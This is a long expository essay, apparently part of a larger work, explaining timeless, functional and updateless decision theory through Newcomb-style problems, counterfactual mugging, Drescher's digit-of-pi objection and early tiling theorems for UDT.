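If CDT is unstable, the next question is which theory is stable and under what conditions. TDT was not an obvious answer, because Wei Dai soon found a game in which agents using it would do better to send a CDT program to play in their place. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some first theorems about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed. An agent using UDT chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to, judged by its original probabilities.

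They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. An earlier version of the agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later version when given the chance. Previous work had mostly studied agents that must prove their successors acceptable before going ahead. It had run into an obstacle from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. The new results start with agents that reason with probabilities, for which the obstacle does not arise in the same form.

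Their formal agent has a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning that they force the policy to give certain responses elsewhere. For every policy π there is also an "effective" policy, eff(π), which behaves identically from the outside but does no rewriting. The simplest theorem needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness: policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Since eff(π) does no rewriting and has the same effective behaviour as π, it follows that

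E(u | the agent's policy is π) = E(u | the agent's policy is eff(π))

Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart that does not modify the agent. UDT 1.1, the version that selects an entire policy at once, thus never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent might still be indifferent, since the theorem does not imply that the agent would resist a change.

Demski and colleagues did not find this very satisfying. An agent that decides everything in one calculation never has to trust the reasoning of a later version of itself, and no realistic agent could choose all its future responses in advance. They turned to UDT 1.0, which chooses each action separately as observations come in. These separate choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both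 times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it does better to press red too, so it misses the $10 and would have a reason to rewrite itself.

One theorem for UDT 1.0 simply assumes the difficulty away. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its individual actions must also look at least as good. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since in effect the agent trusts itself because they have supposed that it believes its decisions are good. Another theorem has the agent reason about its own procedure without knowing which actions it will later take, and it needs five assumptions:

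- A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, and cannot force further self-modification.
- Rewriting oneself to give a response is worth exactly as much as doing the outwardly identical thing without rewriting, given that one would give that response anyway.
- The agent expects the best pair of responses to be worth at least its full calculated value, even when it knows the second response only as "whichever is best".
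- The response that looks best on its own is also the best when the agent considers it together with its other response.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0.

Under these conditions the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The Monday-to-Wednesday example shows why a CDT agent could not pass a comparable test. On Tuesday the agent wants its Friday self to take one box, but on Friday it will think it best to take both.

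The assumptions are demanding. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on self-modification is severe, and they expect that future work can relax it. They compare the expectation about the best pair of responses to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires probabilities that refer to themselves, which are difficult to define without contradiction. Every theorem assumes some form of fairness, and they doubt that any result of this kind could avoid doing so, because an environment could otherwise punish agents just for staying as they are. They present the results as mathematical sketches and think such theorems are far from giving much practical advice. A realistic version would have to cover agents that cannot work out all the consequences of what they know, including what their own programs will do.

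## Choosing a computation's output in timeless and functional decision theory

An agent's program and inputs determine its output, just as 123 and 456 determine their product, but the agent may not have worked it out yet. Yudkowsky called this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty and based timeless decision theory (TDT) on it. He explained the theory in two LessWrong posts in August 2009, both of which rely on an example about calculators.

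### Two calculators and a missing cause

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are about to compute 123 × 456. Suppose you examined every part of both machines before they left Earth but have not done the multiplication, so you don't know what either screen will show. If you then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even if no signal has had time to pass between the planets.

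This inference is uncontroversial, but it is hard to fit into the standard mathematics of cause and effect, much of which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl uses causal graphs, in which each node represents a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached by following arrows out of it. Each node has a rule that determines its value from its parents' values and its own random background factor. The background factors must be independent, because if two were correlated, something would be influencing both and should have its own node in the graph.

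Suppose someone photocopies a letter and sends one copy to Mars and one to Venus in sealed envelopes. If you have not read the letter, you can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one, because the letter is a common cause of both copies. If you read the letter before it was copied, opening one envelope gives you no new information about the other, because knowing the common cause "screens off" each envelope from the other. In general, if neither of two things causes the other and you know the state of all their common causes, what you still don't know about one should be independent of what you still don't know about the other.

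The rule has one exception, which applies when you have observed a common effect of the two things. Rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but once you see that the lawn is wet, learning that it did not rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

Graphs can also show what would happen if something were different. To intervene on a node, you cut the arrows leading into it, set it to the value you want to consider, and recompute its descendants, leaving everything else unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). For example, if you see a man smoke, you may think it more likely that he has a gene for smoking, because evidence travels up the arrows as well as down. But you learn nothing about his genes if you force him to smoke, because you have cut the arrow from the gene to the smoking. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on its own physical act and picks the act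 with the highest expected utility after the intervention.

In the graph for the calculators, the only common cause is the factory that made them and set them up, and you observed the state in which both machines left it. The rule about screening off then implies that the reading on Mars is no evidence about the screen on Venus, which is false. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph lacks a node for the result of 123 × 456. Both screens descend from that node, so the reading on Mars is evidence about the product, and therefore about what the screen on Venus will show.

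This node acts like an ordinary cause even when the machines are unreliable. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, you will suppose that the product is 56,088 and that the third calculator is wrong. The node belongs in the graph of a reasoner who knows what a computation is but has not yet carried it out. Someone who could do any calculation instantly would not need it, because she would never be uncertain about the product.

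### From the calculators to a decision

An agent that is still deciding is in this position with respect to itself. It may know its program and its inputs, but it doesn't know what it will decide until it has finished deciding. If Omega makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent's program, the forecast and the agent's act are like the two screens. A follower of TDT proceeds as follows.

1. It draws a causal graph of its situation.
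2. It adds a node for the output of the computation by which it is now deciding. Arrows run from this node to everything that depends on the output, such as the agent's own act, a simulation that Omega runs, or the act of a copy.
3. It conditions on the known initial state of the computation, which includes its program, beliefs and desires. Outside influences on the decision have to work through this state, so knowing it screens them off.
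4. For each available action, it intervenes on the output node, sets the output to that action, and recomputes all the descendants, including those that lie in the past.
5. It does whatever gives the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky condensed this into a formula:

argmax over A of Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

Here A runs over the available actions and O over the possible outcomes, and U(O) is the utility of an outcome. "Argmax" picks the action for which the sum is largest. The arrow □→ stands for an intervention. P(X = x □→ Y | Z) is the probability that Y results when one sets node X to x, given the facts Z. "Rest of universe" covers the agent's other knowledge, including the initial state of the computation. "This computation" means the computation that is evaluating the formula, and Yudkowsky would write this self-reference with a technique from Gödel's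 work in logic. A causal theorist's formula would differ only in having the agent's physical act to the left of the arrow.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) used an example of Gary Drescher's to show why the agent has to intervene on its output instead of simply supposing that it chooses an action and inferring what follows. An agent has several numbered actions, and action n is worth n. After working out that action 7 is worth 7, it considers action 6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose 6. I always choose the best action, and I know that another one is worth 7. So action 6 must be worth at least 7." This conclusion is false, even though the inference is valid. An intervention prevents the mistake by cutting the output off from the reasons that would normally produce it, so the agent can suppose that it chooses action 6 without inferring that action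 6 must be good. Yudkowsky also thought that the cut might save the formula from an infinite regress, in which calculating its output would require first predicting that output.

He discussed the criticism that this assumes the answer, because the agent stipulates that when it alters one instance of the computation, the others change too. He replied that anyone who wants a correct graph of the calculators needs the extra node, whatever they think about decisions. That seems right, but it only shows that the node should be there. A causal theorist can accept the node, agree that it explains why forecasts match acts, and still intervene one step further down, on the physical act. Yudkowsky concedes this in his 2010 paper on the theory, where he says that one can use such graphs to analyse Newcomb-like problems without adopting his rule for choosing. The case for the rule over CDT rests on the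 results it gives.

### The boxes, the lesion and the twin

The table shows the expected utility of each act under CDT, evidential decision theory (EDT) and TDT in three problems. The payoffs come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), which makes the three problems as alike as possible. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. In the table, q, s and c are probabilities that the agent holds fixed while comparing its options.

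| | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | q × 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Abstain from smoking | s × 1,000,000 | 990,000 | s × 1,000,000 |
| Smoke | s × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | 11,000 | s × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| Cooperate with twin | c × 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Defect against twin | c × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

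A TDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has two paths from the decision to the money:

- output of the computation → agent's act → winnings
- output of the computation → Omega's forecast → opaque box → winnings

If the agent sets the output to "one box", the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99, and if it sets the output to "both boxes", the probability is 0.01. One-boxing therefore has an expected payoff $979,000 higher. A CDT agent treats its act as independent of the computation, so it uses the same probability q that the box is full for both acts.

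Yudkowsky regarded this as a factual mistake as well as a poor way to choose. Suppose a CDT agent sets q to 0.5 because Omega has filled half of the boxes it has offered so far. The agent expects to get $501,000 by taking both boxes, but agents who do this average $11,000. A more careful CDT agent would foresee its own choice and lower q to about 0.01. Its forecast would then be accurate, so the complaint about accuracy applies only to a careless version of the theory, but it would still take both boxes.

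EDT and TDT give the same figures for the boxes, and it takes the smoking lesion to separate them. In this version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000. If smokers have the lesion and abstainers lack it, an EDT agent who ignores what it knows about its own cravings faces the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, with the labels changed. The same goes for a CDT agent. But the graph of a TDT agent is different:

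- lesion → liking for smoking → output of the computation → smoking → pleasure
- lesion → cancer

No arrow leads from the output to the cancer. The agent conditions on its initial state, which includes its liking for smoking, so it has already learned whatever that liking reveals about the lesion. If this puts the probability of the lesion at 0.9, the chance of escaping cancer, s, is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, whatever the agent sets the output to. Abstaining is worth 108,000 and smoking 109,000, so the agent smokes.

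This is the tickle defence again, but under EDT the self-knowledge that leads an agent to smoke may also lead it to take both boxes. A TDT agent can know everything about its own initial state and still take one box. Its graph has an arrow from the output to the forecast, and learning about the causes of the output doesn't remove that arrow.

Against a twin, one output leads to both players' choices:

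- output of the computation → agent's choice → payoff
- output of the computation → twin's choice → payoff

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A TDT agent considers only the cases in which the choices match, so it cooperates. A CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed and always finds defection better by $1,000. An EDT agent also cooperates, but whether TDT and EDT agree depends on why the players are alike. If they tended to make the same choice only because they had both inherited a gene that inclines people to cooperate, the case would resemble the smoking lesion problem, and a TDT agent who knew its own inclinations would defect.

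### The 2010 paper and the gaps Yudkowsky admitted

Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory (TDT), which the Singularity Institute published in 2010, runs to more than a hundred pages. He presented its graphs, which he named "timeless decision diagrams", as an answer to Nozick's question of what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the disease cases. He also offered TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality, and claimed that a CDT or EDT agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate TDT on a large class of problems. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) covers much of the same ground more briefly, using Bayesian networks to argue that CDT and EDT both fail systematically.

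One of the paper's examples, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised, shows what "timeless" means. The predictor fills the opaque box either before the agent chooses, based on a forecast, or afterwards, based on what the agent did. The agent doesn't know which. A second, infallible predictor then announces that the first predictor fills the box after the choice if the agent takes both boxes, and before it if the agent takes one. A CDT agent has no stable choice. If it expects to take both boxes, its act will affect the contents, so it should take one. But if it expects to take one, the contents are already fixed, so it should take both. A TDT agent takes one box and gets the million, because the contents depend on the output of its computation whichever order applies.

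Yudkowsky claimed in *Ingredients* that TDT, if set up correctly, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He had not worked out how to set it up, and said that he lacked a full account of how to draw graphs containing computations that depend on other computations, correlate with them imperfectly, or reason about them without simulating them step by step. An agent in the real world would also have to discover the structure that is given in philosophers' puzzles. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he noted that existing algorithms could learn only small causal networks, even without logical nodes. He defended TDT by arguing that classical causal theorists had even less to say about where counterfactuals came from, since they took them as given.

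He also listed problems about agents who respond to each other's strategies, and Wei Dai soon turned one of these into a counterexample. Omega has some AIs that run TDT, and it invites you to submit another AI to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Omega's AIs can read your program, but when they play, they don't know whether they are facing it or another of Omega's AIs, and the two are equally likely.

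Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. Each of Omega's AIs calculates that if it cooperates, it will get 5 against one of its own kind and 0 against your program, for an average of 2.5. If it defects, its own kind will defect too, and it will get 1 either way. So it cooperates, and your program gets 6. A TDT program would cooperate and get 5. You therefore do better by submitting a CDT program, even if you follow TDT yourself. If you had to play in person, you would want to rewrite yourself to follow CDT first.

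Yudkowsky replied that his claim of reflective consistency covered only problems in which the other party responds directly to what you decide, whereas Omega's AIs respond to how your decision depends on theirs. He added that the AIs might defect whenever someone submits a CDT program, to avoid being exploited. This raises the question of who commits first, which he also considered open. These replies are reasonable, but they leave TDT as a theory for dealing with predictors and copies, with little guidance on other agents who are working out their own strategies.

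### What functional decision theory changed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares renamed the idea and stated it more carefully in their 2017 paper. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and that output answers the question, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" FDT keeps the central step of TDT, which is to intervene on the computation and let every copy and forecast change with it.

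The paper also says that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function, which is the relation the extra arrows represent. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens, may share no causal history, but they will still give the same answer to a sum. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other causally or subjunctively, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence.

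Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. The expression inside the brackets is only the name of a node in the agent's graph. The agent doesn't need to know the value of the node in order to refer to it, any more than you need to know the product of 123 and 456 in order to ask about it. The circularity is harmless, because a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to write a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

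The corresponding rule for CDT intervenes on a node for the physical act instead of the node for the function, and conditions on the observation x. An FDT agent uses x only to select which node to intervene on, so it still considers possibilities that x rules out when it evaluates its options. This makes FDT similar to updateless decision theory. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the same act if nothing correlates with the agent's act except its effects.

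FDT also covers a case that Yudkowsky had left outside TDT, in which an agent cannot tell what it wants. In the 2017 version of the smoking lesion, people with the lesion like smoking and people without it slightly dislike it, but nobody can observe their own preference. The graph then needs two function nodes, one for the agent's decision under each preference, and the lesion determines which of them controls the agent's body. Suppose the agent likes smoking, thinks it has an even chance of having the lesion, and is sure it would abstain without the lesion. It intervenes on the node for its actual preference, though it can't tell which node that is. Smoking is worth 500,500 and abstaining 500,000. The difference is 500 rather than 1,000 because there is only an even chance that this function is in control.

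Yudkowsky and Soares solve the smoking lesion problem but recommend that philosophers stop using it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion, and an EDT agent who believed in the correlation would be mistaken. They prefer other cases against EDT, including one in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip the agent's choice, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a medical check. An EDT agent who is almost certain that it takes the $1 will infer that if it takes the $100, a ray must have hit it. So it takes the $1, which confirms its belief. CDT and FDT agents both take the $100, since taking it would not make a cosmic ray any more likely. The example seems fair, although it is unclear how the agent came to hold such a strange belief about itself.

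The paper also replies to the dominance argument for taking both boxes, which changes the agent's act while holding the forecast fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If "dominates" means "does better while everything that subjunctively depends on the decision changes with it", then one-boxing dominates. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so the dominance argument just restates CDT. Their reply is strongest when the forecast is perfect. If a predictor is wrong once in a hundred games, the act and the forecast do sometimes differ, and the analogy has to allow for a calculator that sometimes breaks.

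A related objection is that an FDT agent who knows it will take one box is 99% sure that the million is there, and should therefore take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to consider taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that its function gives a different output, and in that case the million probably isn't there. The agent assumes that if its act were different, an accurate forecast of it would be different too, without believing that anything travels backwards in time.

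This method requires someone to supply the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any mathematical statement, supposes it true, and works out what else would change, but they did not know how to define one. So they borrowed Pearl's operator and required the graph as an input. Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares called this gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Schwarz raised the same problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he asked what "depends" was supposed to mean.

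### Drescher and the digit of pi

The lack of a definition had already caused trouble for TDT. When Yudkowsky first explained the theory in 2009, Gary Drescher called it more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. Six months later, in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher (2010) described a case in which TDT seemed to give an absurd answer.

He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that another computation depends on yours if supposing that yours has a particular output lets you infer something new about the other's output. Drescher tested this on a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor uses an infallible simulation of you to find out whether you would take only the large box if you saw a million dollars in it. It also picks a very distant digit of pi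 and checks whether that digit is zero. It puts the million in the large box if either you would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both. You know the digit's position but can't compute its value, so you give it a one in ten chance of being zero.

You look and see that the million is there, so you know that exactly one of the two statements is true. The digit of pi is therefore zero if you take both boxes and not zero if you take one. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on your decision. If you also had a billion-dollar bet that the digit is zero, TDT would tell you to take both boxes to win the bet, as if you could choose the digits of pi.

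Considering many such games, with a different digit each time, shows why this is wrong. The digit is zero for about a tenth of one-boxers and about a tenth of two-boxers, so both groups do equally well on their bets. But one-boxers find the million nine times out of ten, while two-boxers find it one time in ten. Everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes does win the bet, because two-boxers see the million only when their digit is zero, but their choice did nothing to make it zero. The digit is like the lesion in the smoking problem, a kind of case TDT was supposed to handle.

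Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished, and he suggested two ways to repair it. One was to build a graph of mathematics itself, showing which facts make which other facts true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical knowledge differently if one got it by observing something physical. You learned about the link between your choice and the digit by looking into a box. The contents of the box are a common effect of your decision and the digit, like the wet lawn, which has two possible causes:

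- output of your computation → simulation → large box
- digit of pi → large box

Intervening on your own output in this graph changes the contents of the large box but not the digit, so taking one box is the better choice.

Drescher doubted that the distinction between reasoning and observation would hold. If an automatic theorem prover prints that a conjecture is true, you have learned some mathematics by looking at a screen, and TDT would make worse errors if it could not use such knowledge. The predictor could also tell you, while your eyes were shut, that it had deduced the million's presence from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. You would then know the million was there through a mathematical proof rather than by seeing it.

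Yudkowsky next proposed treating each completed run of your computation, such as the one inside the predictor, as a physical event whose effects follow by ordinary causation. He admitted that this rule looked somewhat ad hoc, but pointed out that it handled another case. Suppose Omega tells you that you and Agent X make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and Agent X is only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Omega learned that the choices match by running you and reading the paper, so your choice does not control the paper, and you should defect. If you had instead examined two programs and seen that they must give the same answer, without knowing which answer, you could treat your choice as determining both. Yudkowsky wrote that without some such restriction, your decision would end up "correlated" with the price of fish.

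*Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* (2010) gives a simpler form of the puzzle. Your friend Alpha sends you an envelope that holds either £1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a coin toss or on whether some distant digit of pi is odd or even. Omega offers you £10 and truthfully says that it predicted you would refuse the £10 if and only if the million is in the envelope. If Alpha tossed a coin, a TDT agent takes the £10, since its decision has no effect on the coin. But if Alpha used a digit of pi, the digit depends on the decision under Yudkowsky's original definition, so the agent refuses the £10 to get the million. It seems implausible that this difference should matter.

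Drescher was not satisfied with the rule about finished computations, because it used the notion of dependence that it was supposed to explain. He thought that making it precise would require solving the whole problem of which facts to hold fixed and which to let vary when supposing a different choice. He also asked why TDT needed a causal graph at all. With a reliable way to work out the consequences of a mathematical supposition, one could state the entire situation mathematically and ask directly whether the agent's taking one box would lead to a million dollars. Wei Dai answered that he had basically done this in his own theory. When he reread the discussion later, he still could not see what TDT's extra machinery was for.

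## Choosing a policy in updateless decision theory

Dai's theory grew partly out of a problem that TDT could not solve. Vladimir Nesov had posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009, five months before Dai published. Omega rewards you in Newcomb's problem for what it expects you to do, but in Nesov's problem for what you would have done if a coin had landed the other way.

### The counterfactual mugging

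Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks you for the $100. You will never meet Omega again, and you will get nothing in return for paying.

| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
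| You would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, you can no longer win the $10,000, and paying costs $100. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have committed to paying, for instance by signing a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you turned Omega down. Nesov ruled this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all the parallel branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so you can't tell yourself that another version of you is collecting the $10,000.

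The LessWrong reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* reports general agreement that anyone who can precommit to paying should do so, but disagreement about agents who did not precommit. CDT and EDT both lead such agents to refuse. *Updateless Decision Theory*, another LessWrong reference page, explains that the two theories differ on how late an agent would still want to commit. A CDT agent would commit only before Omega scans it, as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent would still commit after the scan if it has not seen how the coin landed and regards its choice as evidence of Omega's prediction.

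TDT does no better. In July 2009 Yudkowsky listed a version of the problem, with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000, among those for which he had no general theory. He thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. But when a TDT agent considers a different output, it supposes that Omega's forecast would change while the coin's result stayed the same. The agent knows that the coin landed on the losing side, so even a favourable forecast would bring it no money. Yudkowsky wanted a way to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but had only informal arguments for doing so.

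### Source code, inputs and outputs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your source code S and a string of data X, which contains all your memories and sensory input. You must return an output string Y as your decision. The question of how to choose Y is about what S should be, so "run S" does not answer it.

Dai began with the consequences of returning Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that runs S on the input X will receive Y, and what it does next may depend on that. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of the choice. A program might also use a different subroutine that always gives the same answer as S, or one that always gives the first bit of S's answer. The choice affects these programs too, and Dai called these effects its logical consequences.

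To cover decisions about the physical world, he treated the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which program it lives in has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might all run. In the simplest case, the value of what happens in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another. The agent's preferences then reduce to a weight for each program, which serves as a probability, and a utility for each way that program might run.

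No agent can trace every consequence of its output, so Dai assumed a subroutine, the "mathematical intuition", that estimates how likely each consequence is. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restated the rule compactly. Let E be one possible combination of histories, with one history for each program on the list, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the intuition gives to E if the agent returns Y on input X. The agent returns whichever Y has the highest value of

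EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all the combinations E. For each X and Y, the probabilities must add up to one. Nothing in the formula removes the programs that X rules out. The input tells the agent which of its outputs it is choosing, and that output may matter in programs where the agent never sees X.

The formula can work only as well as the intuition it relies on, and Dai did not say how to build that intuition. He listed this as an open problem, along with how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also suggested that the list of programs might have to include every mathematical structure, in case they all exist. Later versions of the theory tried to replace the intuition with formal proofs.

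### Running the mugging as a program

Dai wrote the mugging as a few lines of Python, with heads as the side on which the AI has to pay. The program works like this:

1. The AI starts with a balance of $100.
2. If the coin is heads, the program runs S on the input "heads". If S agrees to pay, the balance goes down by $100.
3. If the coin is tails, the program runs Omega's predictor to find out what S would do with the input "heads". If the predictor expects S to pay, the balance goes up by $10,000.

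The AI aims to maximise the average of its balance after heads and its balance after tails. Suppose it receives the input "heads". It can see that if the coin is heads, agreeing to pay leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100. For tails, it has to examine the predictor to judge what the predictor would return. If the predictor is accurate, the balances are as follows.

| S's output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
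|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, although the AI has already seen heads. The AI used that observation to determine which output to choose, but it still included tails in the average. Yudkowsky told Dai that he might have solved one of the open problems on the July list.

The predictor need not be perfect. Let a be the probability that it forecasts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it forecasts payment if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so the AI pays whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01. Estimating a and b is difficult. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that a real predictor would predict some algorithms better than others, so an agent may learn little from its overall success rate. Agents might sometimes want to make themselves easy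 to predict.

### Ordinary prediction without an update

An agent normally learns by Bayesian updating, which means discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. An agent that never learned anything would be useless, so Dai showed that his algorithm can get the same results without updating.

An urn contains five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red. If the ball is red, the AI's score is the logarithm of the stated probability. If the ball is white, its score is the logarithm of one minus that probability. The AI's goal is to maximize its average score over all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could be drawn.

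After one red ball, the AI must give the probability that the next ball is red. It makes this prediction only in the 1,814,400 orders that start with a red ball, which are half of the total, so its answer doesn't affect its score in the others. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of those orders, or four in nine. The AI's average score is therefore highest if it answers 4/9, the same probability it would reach by updating. In Dai's sample run, its later predictions followed the same pattern, and it gave red a probability of zero for the last three balls, when no red ones were left.

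Updating makes a difference only when the agent's response to an observation affects what happens in a possibility that the observation rules out. In the urn example, what the AI would say after a red ball has no effect on what happens after a white one. In the mugging, however, the prize for one result of the coin toss depends on what the agent would do if the coin landed the other way.

The philosopher William MacAskill overlooked this in one of his objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagined someone who expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He argued that a theory that judges acts by her original probabilities would have her choose avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied under the post that, by those same probabilities, her best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns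 out to like, which leads her to choose hummus.

### The repair of 2010

UDT 1.0, the original theory, makes each choice separately, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Dai found a simple case of this in February 2010. Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

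Suppose your number is 1. If you think that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that it chooses B, and you expect nothing either way. If you think instead that choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, then A and B both seem to be worth $10, and you might as well choose A. But the copy with the number 2 can reason the same way and also choose A. You would do better if your mathematical intuition happened to connect 1 with A and 2 with B, but UDT 1.0 gives no reason why it should.

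Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside and compares whole policies.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two of the policies are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the policy in the third row, each copy looks up its number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B.

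In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a whole policy f in place of a single input and output. The agent finds the policy with the highest

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it has received. The maximisation doesn't depend on the input, so the agent has to do it only once. *Updateless Decision Theory* compares the two versions with EDT, and the comparison comes to this:

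- EDT chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given the act and the observation.
- UDT 1.0 chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given that the agent's program responds to this observation with this act.
- UDT 1.1 chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, given that the agent's program follows it.

All three condition on a choice as one would condition on evidence, whereas TDT and FDT intervene on a node in a graph. This is the main technical difference between Dai's theory and Yudkowsky's once neither involves updating.

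The repair takes a lot of computation, since two options and twenty possible observations already give 1,048,576 policies to compare. The repair also relies on both players running the same program. Players with different programs might break the tie differently, and the theory includes no way for them to coordinate.

### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Parfit's hitchhiker, which takes its name from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is probably the case in which keeping to a policy seems most natural. You are stranded in the desert and close to death. A driver offers to take you to town if you will withdraw $100 from a cash machine there and hand it over. You are both entirely selfish, and the driver reads faces so well that you can't fool him. (Yudkowsky gave the part to Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions.)

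A CDT agent knows that once it reaches town it will have no reason to pay. When it promises to pay, the driver sees that it is lying and leaves it to die. An EDT agent fails as well, because once it is in town, refusing to pay is no longer evidence that the driver left it behind. A UDT agent treats the driver as a program that checks what the agent's own program, S, would do with the input "safe in town". The agent lives and loses $100 if S would pay, and dies if S would refuse. So it pays in town, and the driver, who foresees this, picks it up.

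Yudkowsky claimed that TDT also handles Parfit's hitchhiker, though it fails in the counterfactual mugging. The hitchhiker's rescue depends on whether he would pay once in town, so a TDT agent who imagines refusing must also imagine never having got there. In the mugging, the agent's choice has no effect on how the coin landed. The hitchhiker problem is also easier because, if the driver never makes a mistake, nobody who would refuse reaches town, whereas Omega asks half of all refusers for their $100.

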